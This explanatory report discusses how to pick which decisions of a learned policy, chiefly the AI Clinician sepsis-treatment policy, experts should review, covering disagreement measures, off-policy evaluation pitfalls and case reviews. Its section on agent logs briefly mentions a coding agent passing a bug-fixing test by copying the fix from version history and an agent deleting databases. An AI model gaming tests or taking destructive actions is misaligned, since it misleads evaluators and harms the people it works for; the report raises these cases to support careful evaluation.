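# Choosing which cases experts should review when an AI policy departs from existing practice

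## Why must someone choose which of a policy's decisions to read?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, the action to take or the probability of taking each possible action. A learned policy is one that a computer has worked out from data, such as a program that recommends drug doses based on old hospital records, or a language model that issues commands on a computer until it completes a task. Before anyone relies on such a policy, experts in the work usually want to judge whether its individual decisions make sense. The policy makes far more decisions than the experts have time to review, so someone has to choose which ones they read. Much of the research on how to choose looks at starting with cases where the policy departs from existing practice, meaning what human practitioners actually did.

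The best-documented example comes from intensive care. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Two of the main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), and doctors vary widely in how much of each they give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy, which they named the AI Clinician, to recommend doses of both.

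### How the AI Clinician works

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from its published code so that clinicians could examine its recommendations. They used 20,090 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They divided each admission into at most twenty 4-hour steps, from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it.

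A patient's *state* at each step is one of 750 groups of similar readings. A clustering algorithm forms these groups from all the steps in the data, using the 47 variables in the records, which include age, blood pressure, white cell count and ventilator settings. An *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. Each dose has five levels (none, or one of four quartiles of the doses that doctors gave), which makes 25 actions. The policy is trained to maximise the *reward*, which is +100 if the patient is alive 90 days later, −100 if not, and zero at the steps in between. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one admission, with its reward.

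Existing practice enters the system as a *behaviour policy*, a table of how often clinicians took each action in each state. One state occurs 632 times in the training data, and clinicians chose its most common action 161 times, so the behaviour policy gives that action a probability of about 0.25. A second table, the transition model, holds the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. From this table the training algorithm computes a *Q-value* for every state and action, which is the total future reward to expect after taking that action and following the policy from then on:

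Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum is over the possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward on arrival, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ (0.99 in the original) slightly reduces the weight of later rewards. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training excludes any action that clinicians took fewer than five times in a state, so the policy chooses among treatments that doctors used there, though they used some of them only five times or slightly more.

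Nobody had treated a patient by this policy when the paper came out, so its designers used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a learned policy would do from records made under a different one. Their method gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the learned policy was more likely to have produced. On 79,073 sepsis admissions from a separate American database, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the human clinicians, on the scale from −100 to +100. These estimates don't settle whether the policy is better, so someone still needs to read patient charts.

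### How much there is to read

A clinician checking a recommendation needs the notes as well as the 47 variables, because the variables omit much of what the doctors knew. If we assume 30 minutes per admission, which is probably too short, reviewing all 20,090 admissions would take 10,045 hours, or about five years for one person working full time. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported an average trajectory of 14.4 steps in their own data. At that average, the rebuilt cohort would contain nearly 290,000 separate decisions. The number of cases that experts have time to read is the *review budget*. A hospital that can spare a clinician for 20 hours has a budget of 40 charts, or about one in 500 admissions.

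A careful review of one version of a policy may also be poor evidence about the next. The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 candidate models, and small changes in training can alter what such a model recommends. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports an example. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's designers, trained a sepsis policy with 100 patient groups, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first one on treatment about 26% of the time.

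Records of language-model agents, which work in a loop with tools such as a command line, present the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 40 hacking exercises, each run ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per run. A run that reached the limit would come to about 1.9 million words, which would take about 125 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Runs can stop far short of the limit, but there are 400 of them. The paper calls reading everything impractical for large datasets and recommends a mixture of sampling and automated scanning.

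Automation helps with the volume. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a language model to judge 2,184 agent transcripts. But someone still has to check the model's verdicts against the transcripts and decide which transcripts to read.

### What an average score leaves out

Off-policy estimates are averages that can be inaccurate and can measure the wrong thing, so they are a poor substitute for reading a policy's decisions.

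One problem is that the records omit some factors that affect both treatment and outcome, which statisticians call unmeasured confounding. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a population of "healthy" and "sick" patients; the numbers here are invented for this report. Suppose that 500 healthy patients get no drugs and 10 of them die, while 500 sick patients get drugs and 200 die. Without drugs, 300 of the sick patients would have died. An evaluator with no record of who was sick would see a death rate of 2% among the untreated and 40% among the treated, and would conclude that doctors should never treat anyone. Following that advice would raise the number of deaths from 210 to 310.

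Adding severity of illness to the state is the obvious remedy, but no statistical test can confirm that the state then contains everything relevant, as Gottesman and colleagues point out. Someone with clinical knowledge has to make that judgement. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) lists control of the source of infection, decisions about antimicrobial drugs and the clinician's judgement among the things its data may not fully capture. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review of the field, the assumption that no relevant factors are missing is rarely true.

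An estimate of this kind also has very little data to average, because it relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the learned policy recommends at every step. Gottesman and colleagues studied a sepsis policy that picks a single action in each state. Out of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those patients were not typical, since they stayed for 3.7 steps on average, against 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

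The problem has persisted in later work. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024), which concerns a sedative, reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274. *EHR-MPC* (2026) still finds that estimates from recorded trajectories vary widely when the two policies differ substantially. It also evaluates by *rollout*, running the policy in a model of the patient to produce simulated trajectories, but those results depend on how faithful the model is. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) warns that training for the highest value moves the policy towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records. The evidence is therefore weakest where the policy proposes something new, which is where it would be most useful.

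For comparison, the 2018 paper also scored a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) exposed the problem in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, where they reported that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. Gottesman and colleagues had already seen the same result with one of their own estimators, and they explain why it happens. Only patients who received neither drug match a zero-drug policy, and doctors withhold both drugs mainly from low-risk patients.

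Komorowski and colleagues accept this account of the zero-drug score but deny that the same bias favours the AI Clinician. They argue that a biased policy would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This fairly answers the charge that the AI Clinician is effectively a no-treatment policy, but it doesn't establish that the patients who count most in its estimate are typical. Jeter and colleagues had already objected that hard cases in which the policy departs from the doctors barely count, whether the departure would have helped or harmed. Komorowski and colleagues concede that little can be inferred where the two policies differ. Because the method ranks giving no drugs above the decisions of intensive-care doctors, its ranking of another policy above them is weak evidence that the policy is better.

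The 2018 paper also offered a simpler check. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones, and it rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy of their own, a policy that picks treatments at random, and one that never treats. All three graphs were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. The sickest patients get the largest doses, and most of the recommended doses are close to zero by comparison, so almost any policy looks good on such a graph.

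Better statistics would not fix a badly chosen reward, because the estimate adds up the same reward that the policy was trained to maximise. The AI Clinician's reward is based only on survival. Jeter and colleagues object that a policy trained this way cannot learn the basic link between low blood pressure and the need for vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues reply that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short run can worsen long-term survival, and that trials comparing blood-pressure targets have found no difference in mortality. Doctors can reasonably disagree about this, and computing a score from either reward means assuming that one side is right.

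A policy can also depart from practice because its list of actions leaves out treatments that clinicians use. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy whose only decision was whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did. On inspection, they found that the policy was identifying patients who needed more care of some kind, and the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. Once the options included fluids and vasopressors, the excess disappeared.

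Evaluators can usually run a language-model agent and see what happens, which avoids the difficulties of off-policy evaluation. They still have to read the agent's logs, because its score can be misleading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can pass a bug-fixing test either by understanding the bug or by copying the repair from the project's version history. Scores can also be too low. On an airline customer service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the agents' measured performance by nearly 50%.

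### What the review is for

Which cases to read depends on what the reviewer wants to learn. Reviewers commonly want to find flaws in the policy, estimate how often it errs, or judge whether its departures from existing practice are improvements. A selection that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

A reviewer looking for flaws should read the cases most likely to contain them, and a single clear case may be enough to show a flaw. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such events are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so the reviewer should search broadly and tolerate false alarms. Ji and colleagues chose extreme cases for the same reason. Their close readings of just two patients suggested problems that they could then test across the whole dataset.

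Estimating how often the policy errs requires a sample in which every case had a known chance of selection, most simply a random draw. Suppose reviewers read the 200 most alarming of 20,090 admissions and find errors in 60. The error rate across all admissions is then at least about 0.3%, but it could be almost any higher figure.

Part of the dispute over the AI Clinician was about this difference. Jeter and colleagues published the course of one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their reconstruction of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues dismissed it as a single "cherry-picked" trajectory from a different model, and added that outliers are always expected. They were right that one patient can't show how often a model makes bad recommendations, but one patient can show that it is capable of making one. Their stronger objection was about the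 model, which Jeter and colleagues had trained themselves, in 1-hour steps, on a narrower group of 5,366 patients from the same Boston database, all of whom had received both drugs.

Experts can judge whether a policy improves on existing practice only by reading decisions where the two differ. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, observe that a policy must disagree with doctors somewhere if it is to teach anyone something new about treatment. In the 2018 paper's second database, patients received very nearly the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time, so the policy and the doctors would agree in more than half of a random sample of those decisions. The departures chosen for review should include ordinary ones as well as extreme ones, because most of the extreme ones may well be bad, and a reviewer who read only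 those would learn little about the rest. The charts must also hold enough information for an expert to tell which choice was better. Sometimes it will have been the policy's. The AI Clinician was trained because of evidence that current dosing harms some patients, and a reviewer who marks every departure as an error has assumed that it does not.

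## What counts as a disagreement with existing practice?

Two doctors often treat the same patient differently, so a policy can differ from a recorded decision without recommending anything unusual. Researchers measure this difference in several ways, and the measure they choose affects which cases experts review.

### Comparing a single decision

The simplest test is whether the policy picks the action that the clinician took. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compare pairs of trained policies, and they call s a disagreement state if

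π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

where π(s) is the action that a policy picks in state s. A hospital record holds only what one clinician did on one occasion, so the equivalent test there is π(s) ≠ a, where a is the recorded action.

Suppose that clinicians treating patients in the same state chose treatment A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%. A policy that always recommends A, the most common choice, would mismatch 50% of the records. Recommending B would mismatch 55%, though B is also common practice, and recommending C would mismatch 95%. A policy that imitated the clinicians perfectly, by choosing at random in the same proportions, would still mismatch 54.5% (1 − 0.50² − 0.45² − 0.05²). So a high mismatch rate may only mean that clinicians vary in the treatments they choose.

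A recommendation's probability under the behaviour policy, μ(π(s) | s), is a better guide to whether it is unusual. This probability is 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C. Reviewers can flag recommendations below a threshold, such as 1%, or rank them by their surprise, −ln μ(π(s) | s). The surprise is 0.69 for A, 0.80 for B and 3.00 for C, so A and B score similarly and C scores much higher. Every patient in the same state gets the same score, regardless of what the individual clinician did.

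Rarity is hard to estimate because rare actions have few records. If C's 5% comes from five records out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Under the AI Clinician's five-record minimum, a permitted action can fall below 1% only in a state with more than 500 records, and the average state in the rebuilt data has fewer than 400. A threshold that strict would limit the search to the larger states. A state also groups together patients who differ in ways the variables miss. C may be rare in the state as a whole because it is the standard treatment for a complication that only one patient in 20 has.

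Two further measures use the policy's own probabilities. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports the probability that the learned policy would take the clinician's action, π(a | s), and interprets a low value as meaning that the action was highly suboptimal from the policy's perspective. This is easy to confuse with rarity. A policy that picks B 90% of the time and A 10% gives a low value to every clinician who chose A, though A is the commonest treatment and B is nearly as common. The same paper also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities as a whole. One form of it is

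KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(a | s) × ln [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

where the sum is over the possible actions. It is zero for the perfect imitator, which mismatches more than half of the records. For a policy that always picks the same action in a state, it equals the surprise.

### How far apart are the doses?

None of these measures distinguishes a slightly larger dose from a tenfold one. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use the same two drugs as the AI Clinician, with five dose levels for each, and calculate

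d = √[(difference in fluid level)² + (difference in vasopressor level)²]

A policy that gives two levels more fluid and one level less vasopressor than the clinician scores √5, or about 2.2, the same as one that gives two levels less fluid and one level more vasopressor. A reviewer would worry about too much fluid in the first case and too little in the second, so the signed differences are worth keeping. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. An unsigned distance would not distinguish this from overtreatment.

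Grouping doses into levels also distorts the size of a difference. In Tan and colleagues' data, the lowest non-zero fluid level ends at about 50 mL per four hours and the highest covers everything above 520 mL. Doses of 49 and 51 mL therefore count as a disagreement, while doses of 600 and 2,000 mL count as agreement.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, avoid levels by using continuous doses of four sedatives and painkillers. Their agreement score for a hospital stay is

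C = 1 − average of |clinician's dose − policy's dose| / largest recorded dose

with the average taken over every hour and all four drugs. The difficulty here is that a few patients get very large doses, which makes ordinary differences look tiny. If the largest recorded dose of a drug is 100 units, doubling a patient's dose from 5 to 10 lowers that hour's score by only 0.0125. Dividing by a typical dose instead would make the score more sensitive to such changes.

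### How much does the policy's model say is at stake?

The gap in Q-value between the two actions is

G(s) = Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)

On the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, a gap of 20 means that the model predicts a death rate 10 percentage points lower after the recommended action. If A and B have nearly equal Q-values, the gap between them is small, so choosing one over the other counts for little. That seems to suit a reviewer with little time.

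The Q-values come from the policy under review, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, so an action that the model overrates will tend to produce both a disagreement and a large gap. The overrating can be severe. Gottesman and colleagues point out that, with their discount rate and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would be worth about 50. A model-based value of 70 would mean that the policy also cut the average stay to fewer than six steps. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, reports direct Q-value estimates that were 5 to 131 times too high on 44,894 patient trajectories.

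Errors in the two Q-values cancel out of the gap only if they are equal, and there is little reason to expect that, since rarely used actions have the least data behind them. A large gap therefore makes a chart worth reading when looking for flaws, but it is weak evidence that the policy has found an improvement.

Gajcin and colleagues measure the strength of a disagreement between two trained policies by how clearly each one favours its own choice. They convert each policy's Q-values in the state into shares that add up to one (e^Q for each action, divided by the total), then average the two policies' largest shares. They suggest keeping disagreements that score at least 0.8. Hospital records don't contain Q-values for clinicians' decisions, so only the AI policy's half of this measure is available unless someone estimates a second set of Q-values for existing practice.

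### One clinician or practice as a whole?

In a mismatch, the AI policy disagrees with one clinician, while in a rare recommendation, it disagrees with practice as a whole. Either can occur without the other. Recommending B to a patient who received A contradicts that patient's doctor but agrees with 45% of doctors' decisions. Recommending C to a patient who received C matches the record but is still unusual.

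In cancer treatment, a single mismatch with the recorded choice can mean little. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues used the records of 950 patients to train language models to choose a first treatment (*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, 2026). They assume that several treatments may be defensible for the same patient, so their scoring gives substantial credit to a regimen clinically equivalent to the recorded one.

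Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases. Their treatments averaged 2.9 out of 5 for matching the recorded ones, while the best trained model's averaged 3.4. Training had rewarded the model for matching the record, so its lead is not evidence of better medicine. The oncologists may have scored low partly because they worked from a reconstructed record and had only five rounds in which to ask for information and recommend a treatment. Even so, specialists new to these cases often chose a different treatment from the one the patient's own doctor had chosen.

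Chen and colleagues suggest that records pooled from many doctors may mix several "practice phenotypes", meaning recurring patterns in how doctors gather information, interpret it and choose treatments. In the invented state, the behaviour policy would be the same whether every doctor varied from one patient to the next, or half of the doctors always gave A and most of the others always gave B. In the second case, an AI policy could take its first action from one group of doctors and its next action from the other. Measures that score one step at a time can miss this, because each step would look like common practice even though no doctor had ever treated a patient that way.

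The evidence for distinct practice phenotypes is still limited. Chen and colleagues compared the patients of the three oncologists with the most test cases (47, 33 and 23 patients). The best policy's average score ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 across the three groups, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). But the oncologists had treated different patients, so the difference may be unrelated to their styles, and Chen and colleagues say that their results do not establish practice phenotypes. Establishing them would require comparing doctors who treat similar patients. Until then, a hospital that records who made each decision can at least check whether an apparently rare treatment is one doctor's routine.

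Some disagreements are about aims. Gajcin and colleagues describe two self-driving policies that both merge competently, one by slowing down to go behind another car and one by speeding up to go in front. They call such differences preference-based, as opposed to differences in ability.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) explains that doctors in intensive care often stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, and that the data have no label for this. The paper cites studies in which 0% to 84% of intensive-care deaths followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. If a policy trained to maximise survival recommends continuing vasopressors, every measure above will count a disagreement, even though the doctor was no longer trying to prolong life.

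### From single decisions to whole trajectories

Reviewers usually read a whole chart, so they need one score for each trajectory. The obvious candidates are the sum of the step-by-step differences, their mean and their maximum. Three invented patients show how much the choice matters:

| Patient | Steps | Difference from the policy | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | one dose level at every step | 20 | 1.0 | 1 |
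| Y | 20 | four levels at one step, none elsewhere | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Z | 3 | two levels at every step | 6 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ranking by the sum puts X first, ranking by the mean puts Z first, and ranking by the maximum puts Y first. The sum favours long stays, and the mean can hide a single dangerous recommendation. The maximum is better for finding flaws because it exposes such a recommendation, but it is also the most sensitive to a single data-entry error.

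Merely asking whether a trajectory contains a disagreement is nearly useless. Suppose that the policy differs from the clinician at 10% of steps, independently. The chance that a 20-step trajectory contains at least one disagreement is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so 88% of the charts would qualify for review. Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. If they all fell among the same tenth of patients, only 10% of charts would qualify. In practice the share can be higher than 88%, because policies often differ from the record at far more than 10% of steps. Even the policy that Gottesman and colleagues built to copy the doctors' most common action differed from the record somewhere in 96% of trajectories.

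After the first disagreement, the record shows only what happened under the clinician's choices. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor at step 3 and the clinician gives fluids instead. The patient's blood pressure stays low, and the policy recommends a vasopressor again at steps 4 to 8. The trajectory contains six disagreements, but they all come from one difference of opinion. Had the clinician followed the first recommendation, the patient might have been in a different state by step 4, and nobody knows what the policy would have recommended next. With a 10% chance of disagreement at each step, just over half of trajectories reach their first disagreement by step 7, so many later comparisons concern states that the policy might never have reached.

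Whether reviewers should ignore everything after the first disagreement depends on how the hospital plans to use the policy. If doctors can override its recommendations, patients will regularly reach states that the policy would have avoided, so its advice there matters. If the policy will control treatment by itself, those states matter less. Either way, it makes sense to record the first disagreement separately and to treat an unbroken run of similar ones as a single event. In simulated tasks, researchers can restart both policies from the point of disagreement and compare the outcomes, but they cannot do this with a past patient.

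### Do patients do better where clinicians agree with the policy?

Many papers then compare disagreement with outcomes. If patients did better when their clinicians' decisions matched the policy's recommendations, that seems to be evidence for the policy.

Tan and colleagues make this comparison with some care. They average the distance d over each patient's stay, rescale it so that one unit is one standard deviation, and fit

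outcome = β₀ + β₁ × average distance + adjustments for the patient's condition at the start

The adjustments cover age, organ failure, other illnesses, blood lactate, shock index (a measure based on heart rate and blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. For death in hospital, they use the logistic version of this equation and estimate β₁ at 0.48, so each extra standard deviation of distance multiplies the odds of death by about 1.6. For a patient with a 15% risk, roughly the average in their data, that means a rise to 22%. They state that these are associations, not causal effects.

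As a check, they repeated the analysis with a policy that picks doses at random. In the Boston data, the random policy's coefficient was −0.01, which they take as a sign that generic variation in treatment does not explain the main result. In a second dataset, from Amsterdam, the coefficient was 0.24, not far below the 0.31 for a policy trained on an early-warning score.

A random policy is also a weak control for this purpose. With five dose levels, a random recommendation is on average 2 levels away from a clinician who gives either nothing or the maximum, and 1.2 levels away from one who gives the middle dose. This distance doesn't rise steadily with the clinician's dose, so comparing clinicians with a random policy can't reveal a bias that rises steadily with dose.

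Tan and colleagues did not include a policy that never treats anyone, which would be a much harder test because distance from it is simply the size of the dose. Their figures give some reason for concern, since each standard deviation of distance from their policy was associated with about 61 mL more fluid per four-hour step and with more vasopressor. They see this as a sign that their policy achieves good outcomes with lighter treatment. It could equally mean that patients who deteriorated after the start got large doses and died more often, and adjusting for their condition at the start would not remove that effect.

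The inference fails badly in the invented hospital from the previous section. Patients whose doctors' decisions matched a never-treat policy died far less often than the others, but following that policy would have led to more deaths.

The same reasoning underlies graphs of mortality against dose difference. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) plots one and treats low mortality at zero difference as a sign that the learned policy is valid. Each time step on the graph carries the patient's eventual outcome, so a death counts against every earlier decision in the stay, good or bad. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U shape from random and never-treat policies. They considered replacing the dose quartiles with equal-width bins, but nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few bins, with very few of the sickest in the others. They recommend avoiding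 such graphs and asking expert clinicians instead. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also rejects higher mortality among patients whose doses differed from a policy's as evidence for that policy.

Another approach is to measure a policy's agreement with clinicians only among patients who survived. *medR* (2026) does this, but also notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. Survivors are generally less ill and probably need less treatment, so a policy that tends to undertreat could do well on this measure.

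Training can even create an association between agreement with a policy and survival. Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients because the data showed aggressive treatment followed by death and included hardly any similar patients who went untreated. Such a policy disagrees most with the doctors of the patients most likely to die, so patients whose treatment matched its advice would survive more often even though the advice was bad.

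This makes the results of Romero-Hernández and Camara hard to interpret. They trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Agreement with the pain-only policy correlated with slightly higher mortality (0.119), and agreement with the joint policy correlated with lower mortality (−0.316). The joint policy may be safer, as they suggest, but training that penalises deaths will tend to move a policy away from the doses doctors gave to dying patients, whether or not those doses did any harm.

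Their next step is more useful for choosing cases. They looked for the patients on whom the policies and the clinicians differed most, examined their diagnoses, and concluded that the two policies differ because they respond differently to patients with many other illnesses. A clinician could then read charts from that group, both of patients who lived and of patients who died, and judge whether the doses or the illnesses better explain the deaths.

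## What did reviewers find when they read the most surprising recommendations?

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji and colleagues picked cases in which the rebuilt AI Clinician's advice or predictions looked surprising. They compared each patient's recorded stay with rollouts and with the clinical notes, then tested their suspicions on the whole dataset. They hypothesized that surprising cases may reflect flaws in the study's design, such as how it handles time, rather than medical discoveries.

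Each rollout, or simulated stay, starts from a state in a real patient's record. It continues until the stay ends, with the patient alive or dead after 90 days, or until it reaches 20 steps. The computer draws each new state at random from the transition model, so rollouts from the same starting point can differ. Ji and colleagues ran five for each patient.

### How they chose the cases

The first rule looks for unusually aggressive treatment:

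1. In each state, count how often clinicians took the action that the policy recommends.
2. Keep the states where that share is at most 1%. There were 15 of them.
3. Compare the recommended doses with the clinicians' most common doses, and pick a state where the policy gives much more.
4. Find a patient who was in that state and received the common treatment, and start the rollouts there.

The third step has no numerical cut-off. Ji and colleagues plotted the ten states with the rarest recommendations and chose one where the policy and the clinicians differed widely on both fluid and vasopressor doses. Patients in this state had mostly normal readings, with a slightly raised white cell count. Clinicians most often gave no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, which is about enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per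 kilogram per minute, a combination clinicians had chosen in 6 of 632 records.

The second rule looks for surprisingly good predictions. Ji and colleagues ran five rollouts from the first state of every trajectory in the test set, and calculated

gap = mean reward of the five rollouts − reward actually observed

They averaged this gap over all the trajectories that began in the same state and looked at the states where it was largest. The gap can be at most 200, because the scale runs from −100 to +100. They chose a starting state where the records showed a death but every rollout ended in survival.

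For a single patient, a gap of 200 can easily arise by chance. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the AI Clinician's design into a public benchmark, in which 88% of simulated patients survive under the best policy, compared with 77% of the real patients. If every patient had an 88% chance of surviving each rollout, all five rollouts would end in survival 53% of the time. Since 23% of the real patients died, about 12% of patients (0.23 × 0.53) would then show the maximum gap by chance. Averaging over patients reduces this problem only in states where several patients start, so the rule tends to pick small groups who were unlucky. Oberst and Sontag use counterfactual trajectories to try to account for each patient's luck, but this requires extra causal assumptions.

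### A patient recovering from heart surgery

The first patient had coronary artery disease and had come to hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. She had bypass surgery and went to intensive care the same day. Doctors started fluids and vasopressors about 8 hours into the stay, and by 20 hours they had stopped or greatly reduced both. Meanwhile, a radiologist had noted signs of fluid in her lungs. Within a day or so she was awake and breathing without a tube. Her doctors then gave her beta blockers, which suggests her circulation was stable, and diuretics to remove excess fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

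The rollouts began at hour 20. The policy recommended restarting both fluids and vasopressors at larger doses, about when her doctors were preparing to remove fluid. Ji and colleagues concluded that this would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload and of more fluid in the lungs.

The model could not account for her recovery from surgery, because its variables cover readings and recent treatment but not operations. She also may not have had sepsis. The study includes adults who had a prescription for antibiotics, laboratory tests for infection and a score of at least 2 on a scale of organ failure. Heart surgery patients often receive antibiotics as a precaution, and the published extracts from her notes don't mention an infection. Ji and colleagues do not raise this possibility, but if many patients in the data were like her, the policy would partly be learning to treat a different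 problem.

Two other things in her rollouts looked wrong. In two of the five, she left intensive care within 4 hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most of them she was still on the drugs when she left. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and observe her first. Her simulated blood pressure also barely responded to the drugs. Vasopressors take effect within about half an hour, and her real blood pressure had risen after an earlier dose. But in one rollout she received 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute between hours 32 and 36, and her blood pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44. Simulated blood pressures are medians for everyone in a state, so they are an imprecise guide to one person's response, but such a long delay suggests that the model does not capture the drug's effect.

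Jeter and colleagues had already criticised the AI Clinician for recommending vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that doctors vary greatly in how they use these drugs. They also accepted that the model could have learnt some incorrect decisions, and said it was not ready for clinical use. Variation among doctors is a weak defence of the advice for this patient, because doctors had chosen those doses in fewer than 1% of the records for her state.

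### A patient with lung cancer

The second patient had collapsed. His doctors ruled out a heart attack, but scans showed a large mass in his right lung and a lot of fluid around it. The mass was stage IIIA lung cancer, which was the most likely cause of the collapse and his pneumonia. A chest tube drained more than a litre of fluid, and he quickly improved. He received antibiotics and vasopressors in intensive care, and the doctors began to reduce the vasopressors 44 hours into the trajectory. Twelve days after the trajectory ended, the patient, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards.

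In all five rollouts, the patient was alive after 90 days. Two of the simulated stays ended after 4 hours and another after 12 hours, although the average stay in intensive care is 3.3 days. The policy recommended using fluids and vasopressors sparingly. Ji and colleagues thought this was very unlikely to make much difference, because his underlying problem was a tumour, which only aggressive chemotherapy and careful support might have changed.

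The model had no information about the cancer. Anyone reading the notes has the benefit of hindsight, because the rollouts start from his first recorded state and his doctors identified the cancer later. A person with only the information the model had might also have expected him to live, so the prediction is better evidence that the state lacks important information than that the model used its information badly. Missing information is a weaker explanation for the 4-hour stays, because even without the cancer diagnosis, a patient who has just collapsed is unlikely to leave intensive care that quickly.

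Ji and colleagues also suggest that the doctors may already have been prioritising the patient's comfort, while the policy was still optimised for survival. This is uncertain because the recorded decision came well after the trajectory ended. The dates do show how such patients can stay in the data, though. The study tries to exclude people receiving comfort care by removing patients who had received vasopressors, had stopped by the end of data collection, and died within 24 hours of that point. This patient lived too long to be excluded. Tan and colleagues call mortality alone a coarse summary of how a patient fared, and try to improve the reward by learning treatment objectives from clinical narratives.

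### Why the simulated stays ended early

Two odd charts could have been flukes, so Ji and colleagues checked how common each suspected problem was across the dataset. To find out whether stays often ended too early, they ran rollouts under the behaviour policy, which gave simulated patients the treatments clinicians usually gave. The transition model and the behaviour policy both come from the training data, so simulated stays should have been about as long as real ones, but short stays were much more common in the rollouts. The rollouts didn't use the learned policy, so the fault had to be in the transition model.

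They traced it to the way long stays are represented in the data. A trajectory stops after 20 steps even if the patient is still in intensive care, which statisticians call *censoring*. The preprocessing code then adds an artificial final step that takes the patient straight to the 90-day outcome. The training algorithm treats this step the same way as a discharge.

The transition model also doesn't track how long a patient has been in intensive care. Suppose that patients visit some state 100 times, 10 of those visits fall on the 20th step, and nobody is actually discharged from it. The data will contain 10 artificial endings, so the model will give every visit a 10% chance of ending the stay, even one in the first few hours. A simulated patient who spends five steps in states like this has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of leaving. The patients still in intensive care at step 20 may be very ill,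 and if they eventually survive, the model learns that a critically ill patient can go from aggressive treatment to survival in a single step.

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues tested the transition model by comparing the average lengths of real and simulated trajectories. Ji and colleagues point out that an average can hide this fault, which is clearer in the whole distribution. Real lengths formed a bell shape with a large group cut off at the length limit, while simulated trajectories became steadily less common as length increased.

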